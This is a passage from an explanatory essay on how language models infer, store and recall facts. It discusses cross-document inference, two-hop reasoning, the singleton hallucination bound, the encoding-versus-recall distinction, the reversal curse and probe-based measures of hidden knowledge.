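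Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether models can learn a rule or fact that no training passage states. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the inputs and outputs of simple functions, such as dividing by three and rounding down, and gave each function a meaningless name. The models could then write definitions for most of these functions, although no passage had contained one.

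In another experiment, the researchers gave Paris the label "City 50337", labelled four other cities the same way, and trained models on each one's distance and direction from known cities, with some random error added. One exact distance puts a place somewhere on a circle, a second leaves at most two possible points, and a third usually rules out one of them. None of the known cities was within 2,000 kilometres of the labelled city, so no single passage came close to identifying it. After training on about 5,000 passages per city, GPT-3.5 named the right city 56% of the time on average.

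"Paris" is an easy guess for an unnamed city, so Treutlein and colleagues also checked how often the models gave each correct answer when asked about the wrong label. A model that had learned the five cities but not which label belonged to which would be right 20% of the time. The models consistently beat this baseline. When asked what people eat in City 50337, they also favoured French food over food from neighbouring countries. Across the five cities, they gave the right dish an average probability of 57%.

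It is less clear when the inference happened. GPT-3.5 could have retained thousands of separate distances and combined them only when asked. The researchers tested this by putting up to 200 of the passages in the prompt of a model that had not trained on them, and it essentially failed to identify the cities. They concluded that the trained models had probably identified the cities during training. The test used far fewer than 5,000 passages, but increasing the number from 10 to 200 made little or no difference.

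These experiments are good evidence of inference across documents, but under favourable conditions. Treutlein and colleagues built the training sets to test for it, and the results varied a lot with the wording of the question and the difficulty of the task. In ordinary pretraining text, the clues are scattered among a much larger amount of irrelevant material, though the researchers point out that the variety of that text might make some inferences easier.

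### Joining two facts

Suppose Model 0's training text contains one passage saying that Fenwick was born in the same city as the chess player Bence Halmos, and another saying that Halmos was born in Szeged. Neither passage alone gives Fenwick's birthplace, so the fact still occurs zero times. A person who remembered both passages could easily infer that Fenwick was born in Szeged.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, found that models often can't combine two separately learned facts in one step. They trained four models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts from separate documents, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models had high accuracy on questions about either fact, and they did well when asked where Russ's spouse was born if they could write out the steps. When they had to answer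 immediately, they did no better than chance, even though their training had included answers to the same kind of combined question for 450 other couples.

The models did succeed when both facts had appeared in the same training document or were in the prompt. They could also combine an invented fact with a real one. For example, after training on the statement that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often say who created Kevin's favourite language. Balesni and colleagues therefore warn against concluding from their main result that language models can't combine facts without writing out the steps.

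When a test asks a model to combine two real facts, the answer may itself have been in the training text. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, which often appears near her name for other reasons, so they excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

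Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, offer an explanation for the failure to join facts. They trained a small eight-layer model on artificial facts and examined what each layer did. When the model answered a simple question, such as where Hay was born, the lower layers found the answer and the upper layers only turned it into output. In a combined question, the lower layers had to find Hay first, so the upper layers had to find her birthplace. The upper layers had learned to do this only for facts that had served as the second step of a combined question in training.

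A looped design, in which text passes through the same layers twice, substantially improved the results. The layers that find Hay on the first pass can find her birthplace on the second. The improvement fits the proposed explanation, though the model was far smaller than a commercial one.

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar limit in text that reads more like ordinary prose. The researchers wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. For one group of these people, their small baseline model correctly answered 97% of single-fact questions but only about 1% of questions that combined facts, such as when someone's friend was born. Adding training passages that combined facts about the other people raised accuracy on new combined questions about them to as much as 78%, but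 accuracy for the first group stayed at 1% to 2%. The models seem to have learned something about particular people rather than a general way of joining facts.

Models also have difficulty combining facts when all of them are in the prompt. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2*, gave models six short statements. Three gave people's birth years, and each of the other three said that another person was born in the same year as one of them. The models had to give the birth year of someone in the second group, and guessing among the three stated years would be right 33.3% of the time. The best models, with 8 billion weights and a trillion tokens of training, were right about 50% of the time, and adding 500 tokens of other text to the prompt removed most of that advantage over guessing. Balesni and colleagues got better results with facts in the prompt, but they used models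 that had been trained further after pretraining, while Allen-Zhu tested models straight after pretraining.

A model can also lose the ability to combine facts that it still remembers. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, designed looped models, some of which almost perfectly answered questions that required combining two facts when trained only on the answers. When the researchers trained the models to predict every token, as in ordinary pretraining, accuracy on these questions rose and then declined, even though the models could still recall both facts.

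The largest commercial models of 2026 can answer some questions that require combining several facts, even without writing out the steps, so these experiments don't set a limit for them. But their developers don't disclose the training text, so outsiders can't check whether the combined answers were in it.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, looked for facts that a model could give in answer to questions but could not complete when given the start of the source passage. These made up fewer than 0.5% of cases when the model answered without written reasoning. They call facts that a model gets right only after reasoning "inference without encoding". The 0.5% figure probably understates how often models guess correctly in ordinary use, because they chose facts that are hard to guess and also required correct answers to reversed questions.

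### Whether an inferable fact is already known

Most people have never considered whether zebras wear overcoats, but anyone asked will immediately answer that they don't. Philosophers disagree about whether such a person believed this before being asked. Those who think so call it an implicit belief, one that a person holds without ever having thought about it.

The case for implicit belief is that people don't seem to learn anything when asked whether zebras wear coats. A person planning a safari already acts as though they don't, and would be astonished to see one that did. If people believed only what they had explicitly considered, they would believe very little.

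The opposing view is that the person was ready to form the belief but formed it only on hearing the question. If they already believed it, it is hard to say where implicit belief stops. Anyone who can add can work out that 48,391 and 27,566 make 75,957, but it would be strange to say that they knew this all along. Limiting implicit belief to easy conclusions doesn't settle the matter, because ease is a matter of degree and people sometimes miss easy conclusions. Someone may know that a friend's birthday is the ninth and that today is the ninth, and still not realise that today is the friend's birthday.

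Treutlein and colleagues' city experiment fits the first view fairly well. The trained models could often identify City 50337 without working through the distances, and could use the answer in questions about food. If the researchers are right that the inference took place during training, the models had the result before anyone asked. Balesni and colleagues' invented couples fit the second view better. The models had both facts and could work out a birthplace, such as that of Russ's spouse, by writing out the steps. But their immediate answers were no better than guesses, so it is a stretch to say that they already knew the birthplace.

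Ease is an awkward standard for models, though, because different things are easy for them than for people. Anyone who remembers the two facts can easily tell where Russ's spouse was born, while few people could identify a city from thousands of inexact distances. For the models in these experiments, it mattered a great deal whether two facts had appeared in the same document, which has little to do with how obvious the conclusion is. Someone who accepts that people have implicit beliefs could reasonably refuse to attribute them to a model that fails at such simple combinations, or could decide fact by fact, attributing to the model whatever it can give reliably without working it out.

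A count of zero doesn't decide between these views, because it only counts passages that state the fact. Thousands of passages could still bear on it, as they did for City 50337. Writers also leave out what their readers take for granted, so some of the most obvious facts may have very few occurrences. (The zebras are now a poor example, since philosophers keep writing about their overcoats.)

If Model 0 answers "Szeged", it can't be recalling a statement of Fenwick's birthplace, because its training text contained none. It may have guessed from her first name or inferred the answer from the passages about Halmos. Training another copy of the model without the passage that gives Halmos's birthplace would help distinguish these explanations. If the copy no longer answers "Szeged", the original was probably relying on that passage. If it still does, the original probably guessed or used some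 other clue in the text.

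## Facts that appeared exactly once

Suppose the single passage that gives Model 1 Orsolya Fenwick's birthplace also gives her birthday, 9 March. A model can't work out the date from her name, job or home city, so one that never met the passage can only guess among 365 days. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) calls such facts arbitrary and contrasts them with systematic facts, such as 572 being smaller than 120,523, which a model can work out from a rule.

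Arbitrary facts are useful for studying single occurrences because a model is unlikely to guess them correctly. A theorem about such facts relates the number that appear once in training to the rate at which a model produces falsehoods. The theorem does not prove that models forget facts that appeared only once.

### Estimating what the training text left out

A training set might contain 1,000 mentions of birthdays, covering 300 people. Of these people, 200 have one mention each and the other 100 share the remaining 800. How likely is the next mention from the same source to give the birthday of someone who isn't among these 300?

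We can estimate the answer without information about people who are missing from the data. We set aside one of the 1,000 mentions and check whether the other 999 include the same person. They won't if that person has only one mention. Repeating this for every mention gives 200 new birthdays out of 1,000, so the estimate is 20%. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. The 200 people mentioned only once account for 20% of the mentions and two thirds of the people.

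The same result follows from a short calculation. Suppose the mentions are independent draws and each draw has probability $p_i$ of concerning person $i$. That person is absent from all $N$ mentions with probability $(1-p_i)^N$, so the expected chance that the next mention concerns someone new is

$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^N$$

Person $i$ has exactly one mention with probability $Np_i(1-p_i)^{N-1}$. Adding this up over everyone and dividing by $N$ gives the expected share of singletons:

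$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{N-1}$$

The two sums differ only by one factor of $(1-p_i)$ in each term, and the gap between them is at most $1/N$, which is a tenth of a percentage point in this example.

Any one sample can differ from these averages. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses a limit on the estimate's error that holds whatever the probabilities are. With 1,000 mentions, the true chance is within about 16 percentage points of the estimate at least 95% of the time. With a million mentions, the margin is about half a point.

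The guarantee depends on independent draws, but people copy text from one web page to another. If someone reposted every page once, no fact would appear exactly once and the estimate would fall to zero, even though just as many birthdays would be missing. *Forking* (2026) reports a test on real text that used counts from about 50 million tokens to predict how often new continuations would follow familiar contexts in another 49 million. The estimate was too low, and the paper notes that natural text departs from the independence assumption.

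### The singleton theorem

Kalai and Vempala used this estimate to derive a minimum rate at which a model hallucinates, or produces plausible falsehoods. They assumed that the training text contains no errors, that each document states at most one fact, and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Under these assumptions, a calibrated model that generates text without being asked a question produces falsehoods at a rate at least close to the share of singletons, which they call monofacts. A model is calibrated in this sense if the statements to which it gives a certain probability have that same probability, on average, in the source of the training text.

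Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and can abstain by answering "I don't know". In their setting, each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from a set of plausible ones. The training text consists of $N$ questions with responses, and each response is either correct or "I don't know". Their Theorem 2 states that, with probability of at least 99%,

$$E \ge S - \frac{2}{W} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt N} - \delta$$

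- $E$ is the probability that the model gives a wrong answer when users ask each question as often as it comes up in the source of the training text. Abstaining doesn't count as an error.
- $S$ is the singleton rate: the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by $N$. A response of "I don't know" doesn't count as an answer.
- $W$ is the number of plausible wrong answers to whichever question has the fewest. For birthdays it is 364, so the term is about half a percentage point.
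- The term with $\sqrt{N}$ allows for unrepresentative samples and shrinks as the training set grows.
- $\delta$ measures miscalibration.

With a singleton rate of 20% and no miscalibration, the minimum error rate is about 19% for a billion training examples and 7.7% for a million. For the 1,000 mentions above, the sample-size term alone subtracts about 2.4, so the minimum is below zero and the theorem doesn't rule out any error rate.

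For birthdays, $\delta$ depends on the group of responses to which the model gives a probability above 1 in 364. It is the difference between how often the model's own responses fall in that group and how often responses from the training source do. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps $\delta$ small, because otherwise scaling the whole group's probabilities up or down would reduce the error that training minimises.

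A badly calibrated model can escape the bound. One that always answers "I don't know" is never wrong, but if only 5% of the training responses are "I don't know", its calibration error $\delta$ is 0.95. Kalai and colleagues note that a question-and-answer database with a calculator would also never hallucinate if it abstained on everything else. They therefore regard hallucination as inevitable only in models that have had no training after pretraining. Such training often makes models less calibrated.

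### Which errors the bound counts

Kalai and colleagues give an example in which 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, and they expect a pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The proof is about birthdays the text never gave, though a reader could easily conclude that the errors fall on the facts that appeared once.

In the proof, Kalai and colleagues turn the model into a classifier that accepts a date if the model gives it a probability above 1 in 364. They test the classifier on an equal mixture of true answers and randomly chosen wrong ones. For someone whose birthday never appeared, the training text contains no information about the date, so we may as well suppose that chance picks it after training ends. If the classifier accepts a fraction $q$ of all dates for that person, it rejects the true date with probability $1-q$ and accepts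 a random wrong one with probability $q$, on average. Its expected error rate is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-q) + \tfrac{1}{2}q = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

whatever $q$ is. Kalai and colleagues show separately that the model's own error rate is at least twice the classifier's, apart from the small correction terms. So each unseen question adds its full probability of coming up to the minimum error rate.

The sum in the proof includes only errors on questions that the training text never answered. Errors on answered questions could only add to the total, so a proof of a minimum can ignore them. The proof uses the singletons because their share is an estimate of how often unseen questions come up.

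The other half of Theorem 2 makes this plainer still. It gives a calibrated learning method whose error rate is at most

$$S - \frac{S}{W_{\max}+1} + \frac{13}{\sqrt N}$$

Here $W_{\max}$ is the largest number of plausible wrong answers to any question. The method memorises every answer in the training text. On unseen questions it abstains as often as the source does and otherwise picks an answer at random. With a large training set, its error rate is almost exactly the singleton rate, even though it remembers every singleton.

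In the example with 300 people, such a model would be right about all of them and wrong about nearly everyone else, for an error rate of about 20%. A model that forgot the 200 singletons would also be wrong whenever those people came up again. The Good–Turing method also estimates how often that happens, as twice the number of people mentioned exactly twice, divided by $N$. With 50 such people, the estimate is 10%, so the second model would be wrong about 30% of the time. Both error rates are consistent with a minimum of 20%.

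The theorem therefore concerns models like Model 0, whose training data never included Fenwick's birthday. Only experiments can show whether Model 1 retained the date.

### Replies and refinements

Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for pretraining to cause hallucinations about facts that usually appear more than once. These include references to articles, since most articles are listed in several indexes and on their authors' web pages. Models have still invented references, and Kalai and Vempala suggest other causes for this, such as limited capacity.

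Theorem 2 also assumes that questions come up as often in use as in the training text. Kalai and colleagues concede that this assumption is unrealistic and say that error rates may be even higher when it doesn't hold. Error rates could also be lower, for instance if users mostly asked about famous people.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by varying the singleton rate. They trained very simple models, which choose each item based only on the one before, on 10,000 film facts from a database. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated statements that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration rose too, so an error rate well below the singleton rate doesn't contradict the theorem.

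They then fine-tuned small language models on invented biographies. In one experiment, they repeated 5% of the biographies ten times near the end of training. T5-Small made roughly 40% fewer false statements, while its accuracy at completing prompts such as "[Name]'s birthday is" stayed about the same. The effect of timing depended on the type of model. For two versions of GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of most chatbots, repeating biographies at the end increased hallucination, while repeating them at the start reduced it by 8–10%.

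Repeating facts in training probably reduces hallucination because the model then generates the facts it has learned well more often. This makes its free output more truthful, even though it can recall no more facts than before. For example, a model that only ever repeated one true sentence would never hallucinate. Miao and Kearns therefore measure hallucination in free text separately from errors in prompted recall.

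They also suggest that singletons are the facts "most vulnerable to hallucination" because the model has less confidence in them. This is plausible, and in their experiments accuracy on prompts was higher when the data contained fewer singletons. But the claim doesn't follow from the theorem, which would hold even if the model remembered every singleton.

Giving up calibration doesn't by itself stop a model from hallucinating. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, define a model's innovation rate as the probability it assigns to statements outside its training data. If all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, as Kalai and Vempala assume, and few of them are true, a model that innovates will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. For example, if one unseen statement in a million is true and the model assigns 20% of its probability to unseen statements,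 almost all of that 20% should go to falsehoods. More training data helps only if it lowers the innovation rate.

In this framework, a fact is any statement that the source of the training text can produce. Das and Srivastava point out that the framework has no independent notion of truth. For a model trained on a sample of Wikipedia, a true statement found nowhere in Wikipedia would count as a hallucination.

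Assuming that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true works for birthdays but not for science, where some untested ideas are far more promising than others. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes a set of candidates, each with a probability between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ of being true. The expected ratio of true candidates to false ones in the model's output then lies between $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ and $\beta/(1-\beta)$. If every candidate has an even chance of being true, the model should produce one discovery for each false candidate.

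Uzunoglu and colleagues trained two models to propose chemical formulas with given properties, then checked the proposals against materials added to a database later. Models trained on data with a higher singleton rate rediscovered more of these materials. They also made more false proposals when the test materials came from the same version of the database as the training data. The effect remained when the researchers fixed the number of different element combinations in the training data, so variety alone doesn't explain it.

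Each singleton in this experiment is a combination of elements, such as iron and oxygen, that appears once in the training data. One combination can form several materials, so a singleton is not quite a fact. The experiment shows that this kind of rarity can help a model find new materials, but it doesn't measure how well the model remembers a material that appeared once in training.

### Whether one occurrence leaves a usable trace

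*Memory Dial* (Zhang and Emami, 2026) directly studies text that appeared once in training. Its method mixes the usual training objective with a sharpened version, which uses a temperature of 0.1 to exaggerate the differences between the model's scores. A setting called $\alpha$, unrelated to the $\alpha$ above, controls the mixture. Training is ordinary when $\alpha$ is 0, and higher values are meant to make the model memorise more.

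The researchers gave the models the beginnings of sequences that occurred exactly once in the training text and measured the negative log probability of the endings. It was 3.42 with ordinary training, 3.18 at a setting of 0.3 and 2.94 at 0.6. If these are averages per token, as their size suggests, the typical probability of the right token rose from about 3% to about 5%.

All these models were trained on the sequences, so the test compares ways of training, not models that were trained on a sequence with models that weren't. There was no control group of similar sequences left out of training, so the improvement could come partly from better prediction of text in general. Accuracy on unseen multiple-choice questions hardly changed in the main experiments, which is some evidence against that explanation.

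Another result is harder to reconcile with it. On a different dataset, Zhang and Emami compared a model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, on seen and unseen examples. Perplexity was lower on seen examples, but the gap shrank from 5.70 to 0.58 as the setting rose from 0 to 1. They interpret the smaller gap as a sign of stronger memorisation, but memorising the seen examples should widen the gap.

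Even with a proper control, the test would show only that a model can continue a passage more easily after training on it, because the researchers didn't ask the models about facts in the sequences that appeared once. A model might give a slightly higher probability to "9 March" after the opening words of Fenwick's profile and still be unlikely to give that date when asked for her birthday.

Experiments that insert text at random have the missing control. Wei and colleagues found almost no detectable trace of a biography that appeared once in the training data of their 1-billion-weight model, though a single copy of a test question with its answer did raise accuracy. Chang and colleagues' single insertions produced an immediate gain that then faded. A single occurrence can change a model's predictions, but this evidence gives little reason to expect reliable recall of an ordinary sentence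 that appeared once, long before the end of training.

### Being told something once

People sometimes remember a fact for years after hearing it once. If a colleague mentions that Fenwick's birthday is 9 March, a listener who shares the birthday may never forget it. Most of us would say the listener knows the date, if the colleague was trustworthy. Hearing a fact once can therefore be enough to know it, as long as the listener remembers it.

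People also forget much of what they hear once, so it would be unfair to compare a model's average fact with a person's most memorable one. Hearing a fact once also differs from training on it once. The listener may notice the coincidence, think about it on the way home and mention it to a friend, rehearsing the fact several times after one telling. Ordinary pretraining adjusts Model 1 slightly on the passage and then continues with other text. It has no step that returns to Fenwick's birthday because the date is interesting.

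A model with the passage in its prompt is a closer match for the listener just after lunch, though the prompt doesn't change the model's weights.

### Correct answers on some tries

Suppose Model 1 gives Fenwick's birthday as 9 March on three tries out of ten and other dates on the other seven. If it were guessing blindly, with guesses spread evenly over the year, the chance of exactly three correct answers would be about one in 400,000. That seems to prove that the model retained something from the passage.

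The calculation assumes, however, that a model that had not learned the date would guess every day equally often. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three tries it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. A model that often guesses 1 January would often be right about people born that day, and so would seem to know their birthdays even if it had not learned them.

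A fairer test is to ask Model 1 for the birthdays of other little-known people, or to train a copy without the passage and ask it for Fenwick's. If Model 1 answers "9 March" 30% of the time for Fenwick, and that answer comes up 0.3% of the time in both comparisons, the passage made the right answer a hundred times as probable. That would be strong evidence that the passage left a trace in the weights, and that the trace can affect an answer when the passage isn't in the prompt. Three correct answers about her birthplace would be weaker evidence, because "Szeged" is much easier to guess.

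A model can show a trace of a fact and still be far from recalling it reliably. Someone who asks Model 1 once would have a 70% chance of getting the wrong date, and couldn't tell from the answer alone whether it was right. A model set to give its most probable date would always answer "9 March" if the other 70% were scattered over dozens of dates, but would always answer "9 May" if that date alone had 40%.

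## Facts that are stored but cannot be recalled

If Model 10 can't answer when asked where Fenwick was born, its ten passages may have left nothing usable in the weights, or they may have left something that the question doesn't bring out. The wrong answer looks the same either way. Calderon and colleagues call the first case "empty shelves" and the second "lost keys", and in February 2026 they published a test designed to tell them apart.

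### Encoded facts and known facts

The test uses 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. Each fact connects two things, such as a band and its bassist, and comes with six prompts that a model must complete or answer in its own words. Two prompts include the article's text up to the answer. One stops there mid-sentence, and the other adds a question. The remaining four are questions without the article's text. The answer to two of them is the thing the article mentions second, and the answer to the other two is the thing it mentions first. Each pair has one question worded much like the article and one worded more casually.

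Thirteen models responded to each prompt eight times at a temperature of 1, and another language model marked the answers. The grade for a prompt $q$ is

$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}$$

where $c_q$ and $i_q$ are the numbers of correct and incorrect answers. Answers that are too vague to mark count as neither.

A model encodes a fact if its grade is above 0.5 on at least one of the two article prompts. It knows the fact, meaning it can recall it robustly, if its grade is above 0.5 on all four questions. The researchers measured encoding without written reasoning, so that the model had less chance to work out the answer from other facts. They measured knowledge both with and without written reasoning.

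One of the facts is that three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. These are invented results for a model answering without written reasoning:

| Prompt | Correct | Incorrect | Grade |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Article text, stopping before the bassist's name | 7 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Article text, then a question about the bassist | 8 | 0 | 1.00 |
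| Who was the bassist? (close wording) | 6 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Who was the bassist? (casual wording) | 5 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Which band did Paterson help form? (close wording) | 4 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Which band did Paterson help form? (casual wording) | 3 | 5 | 0.38 |

This model encodes the fact, since either article prompt would have been enough. It doesn't know the fact, because it fails both questions that ask for the band. On the first, it gets four of eight answers right, one short of the required majority. If written reasoning raised its score above 0.5 on all four questions, the fact would count as recalled only with reasoning. Otherwise, it would count as a recall failure.

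### What the thirteen models could recall

The strongest models encoded nearly all the facts but directly recalled far fewer. The results for five of the models, as percentages of facts, were:

| Model | Not encoded | Encoded, not recalled | Recalled only with reasoning | Recalled directly |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 72.2 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 21.5 | 61.6 |
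| GPT-4.1 | 4.1 | 19.6 | 10.3 | 65.7 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion weights | 23.1 | 31.6 | 8.6 | 36.2 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The rows add up to slightly less than 100% because they leave out facts that a model got right with reasoning but did not encode. The two middle columns add up to the share of facts that a model encoded but could not recall directly, which was 26% for Gemini-3-Pro and 34% for GPT-5.

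Increasing the size of the Gemma models seems to have improved both storage and recall. Direct recall rose from 6% of encoded facts in the smallest model to 47% in the largest. Calderon and colleagues conclude from the same results that making a model larger increases what it stores but doesn't necessarily improve what it can recall. Recall failures did become more common, rising from 13% to 32%, but a model can have a recall failure only on a fact it encodes, and the largest model encoded many more facts.

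Calderon and colleagues also compared facts from the least-read and most-read fifths of the articles. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-read fifth and 99.5% of those from the most-read fifth, a gap of 5 points. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% from the least-read fifth and 84.6% from the most-read fifth, a gap of 21 points. They argue that the strongest models have stored most rare facts but have difficulty recalling them. Earlier researchers had usually explained poor results on rare facts as a failure to learn them.

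The gap was smaller for encoding (5 points) than for recall (21 points) partly because encoding was already close to 100%, which left little room for a gap. Gemini-3-Pro was 11 times as likely to fail to encode a fact from a little-read article as one from a widely read article, and 2.4 times as likely to fail to recall a fact it had encoded. Recall failures were still far more common, affecting about 35% of the facts in the little-read group.

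### How well the test separates storage from recall

Part of the gap between encoding and knowing comes from the definitions. A model encodes a fact if it passes at least one of two article prompts, but knows it only if it passes all four questions. A hypothetical model with a 75% chance of being right on each try, with or without the article, would pass at least one article prompt for about 99% of facts and all four questions for about 62%. Those figures are close to GPT-5's.

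Calderon and colleagues repeated the analysis with a threshold of 0.99, which in practice requires all the gradable answers to be right. The strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts. The imaginary model would pass this test for only 19% of them, so GPT-5 isn't like that model. The article does help, but the size of the gap depends on how strictly one defines knowing. Of the facts it encoded, GPT-5 directly recalled 83% in the article's direction, 74% in the opposite direction and 65% in both.

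The article might help because the text before the answer, which averages 116 words, is long enough to contain hints. If the text about Fenwick mentions a childhood beside the river Tisza, Model 0 could complete "Szeged" because the city lies on that river, and the test would count it as encoding a fact that was never in its training data.

The researchers used a language model to remove facts that were easy to guess. The smallest Gemma model encoded only 14% of the rest, so the hints can't usually be obvious. But GPT-5 might be able to use hints that are too subtle for a model with 1 billion weights. Giving a model articles about events after its training would show how often it completes facts it can't have stored.

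Page views are also a rough measure of how often a fact occurs in the training data, as Calderon and colleagues acknowledge. They expect a more direct measure to show a stronger pattern. All the facts in the test come from the openings of Wikipedia articles, which other websites often copy, so even a fact from a little-read article may have occurred dozens of times. The test therefore provides little evidence about facts that a model met only once.

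### Facts learned in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues had noticed the difficulty with reversed questions several years earlier, in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, each worded 30 different ways but always in the same order. Some facts put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others put the description first.

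When the description came before the name in training, GPT-3 gave the right name 96.7% of the time if the question supplied the description, but the right description only 0.1% of the time if the question supplied the name. For facts with the name first, it was right 50% of the time in the trained direction and 0% in reverse. In that reverse test, GPT-3 gave the right name no higher probability than a random name from the training set.

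Training on the sentence about Barrington makes the film's title more probable after her name, but it does not make her name more probable after the title. This helps explain the failure. Models can answer both questions if the sentence is in the prompt.

Other ways of training reduce the problem. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which is trained partly to fill in gaps in text, scored about 80% on one reversal task, while Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which greatly improved the models' answers to reversed questions.

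Berglund and colleagues saw a similar pattern for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time, even though one right answer in ten tries counted as a success. It named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. The researchers suspected that few passages in the training text mention the parent first, but they couldn't check because they had no access to the text.

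Recall therefore depends on the order of names in each passage as well as on the number of passages. Suppose one in twenty passages about Fenwick's birthplace mentions the city first, as in "Szeged's best-known hydrologist is Orsolya Fenwick, who was born there". Model 1,000 would have trained on about 50 such passages, while there is a 60% chance that Model 10 would have trained on none. Golovneva and colleagues similarly argue that the problem persists in very large training sets because of Zipf's law, the pattern in which a few things appear very often and most appear rarely.

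When Calderon and colleagues gave models four options to choose from in the 2026 test, reversed questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. The researchers conclude that models do learn the association in both directions, and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall.

The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion, because a multiple-choice question includes the answer among its options. A model that had learned only to recall Bobby Paterson when given Love and Money could check each band on the list and pick the one that brings up his name. GPT-5's score of 74% on reversed questions without options is better evidence that it can recall facts in both directions, though its training text may have stated many of those facts in both orders.

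### Written reasoning as an aid to recall

Letting models reason in writing before answering narrowed both gaps. GPT-5's disadvantage on reversed questions fell from 9 points to 2, and Gemini-3-Pro's disadvantage on facts from little-read articles fell from 21 points to 12.5. In models trained to reason this way, reasoning recovered between 40% and 65% of the facts they encoded but had not directly recalled, and no more than 20% of the facts they did not encode.

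It isn't obvious why reasoning should help a model recall a single fact, such as where the band Oasis played its first show. Calderon and colleagues found that with reasoning, models trained to reason gave the right answer more consistently. More varied answers would not explain this, though they would make a model more likely to be right at least once in eight tries. Variety may explain the gains of the larger Gemma models, which reasoned only because they were prompted to and became less consistent.

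A model might also infer the answer. It could recall that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played, and conclude that the band played its first show there. Or writing about the band's early days might make the stored fact itself easier to produce.

Calderon and colleagues favour this last explanation, because the questions don't require several steps and reasoning helped far more with encoded facts. But they acknowledge that a model that hasn't stored a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it, so inference could produce a similar pattern. Their Oasis example shows that a model may be able to infer the answer even to a simple question.

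*Thinking to Recall* (2026), which Calderon and colleagues cite as concurrent work, attributes the benefit to two mechanisms. Writing more tokens gives the model more computation before it answers, and the related facts it writes down can prime the right answer.

### Right answers that a model never gives

Some researchers look for stored facts in a model's internal computations instead of its answers. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, pair every right answer to a question with every plausible wrong one and score each answer. They then measure how well the model knows the answer by

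$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The score can be the probability the model gives the answer, or the probability that it outputs "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. It can also come from a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity to predict whether an answer is right. The researchers trained the probe on other questions so it couldn't learn the answers itself. If the probe produces a higher $K$ than any score based on the model's output probabilities, they say the model has hidden knowledge.

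For example, they asked a version of Gemma with 9 billion weights which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. They paired each of the two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", with each of four wrong ones, making eight pairs. The answer probabilities ranked the right answer higher in three pairs, the "True" probabilities in five, and the probe in all eight.

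Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The probe's $K$ was on average 40% higher than the best score from the output probabilities, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 tries.

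The more wrong answers there were, the more surprising that 9% is. A random ranking would put the right answer first one time in five if there were four wrong ones, as in the Volvo example, and about one time in a hundred if there were a hundred. The researchers also had to add the missing right answers from a database, while the wrong answers came from the model. If the probe also tended to rank wrong answers from that database highly, its ranking would be weaker evidence of what the model had stored.

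This hidden knowledge was hard to use. Choosing the answer that the probe ranked highest among the 1,000 raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32% if the right answer had always been among the 1,000. Calderon and colleagues suggest that a model may be able to recall seemingly hidden facts if it is simply given a different context, such as the text of the article.

### Supplying the start of the answer

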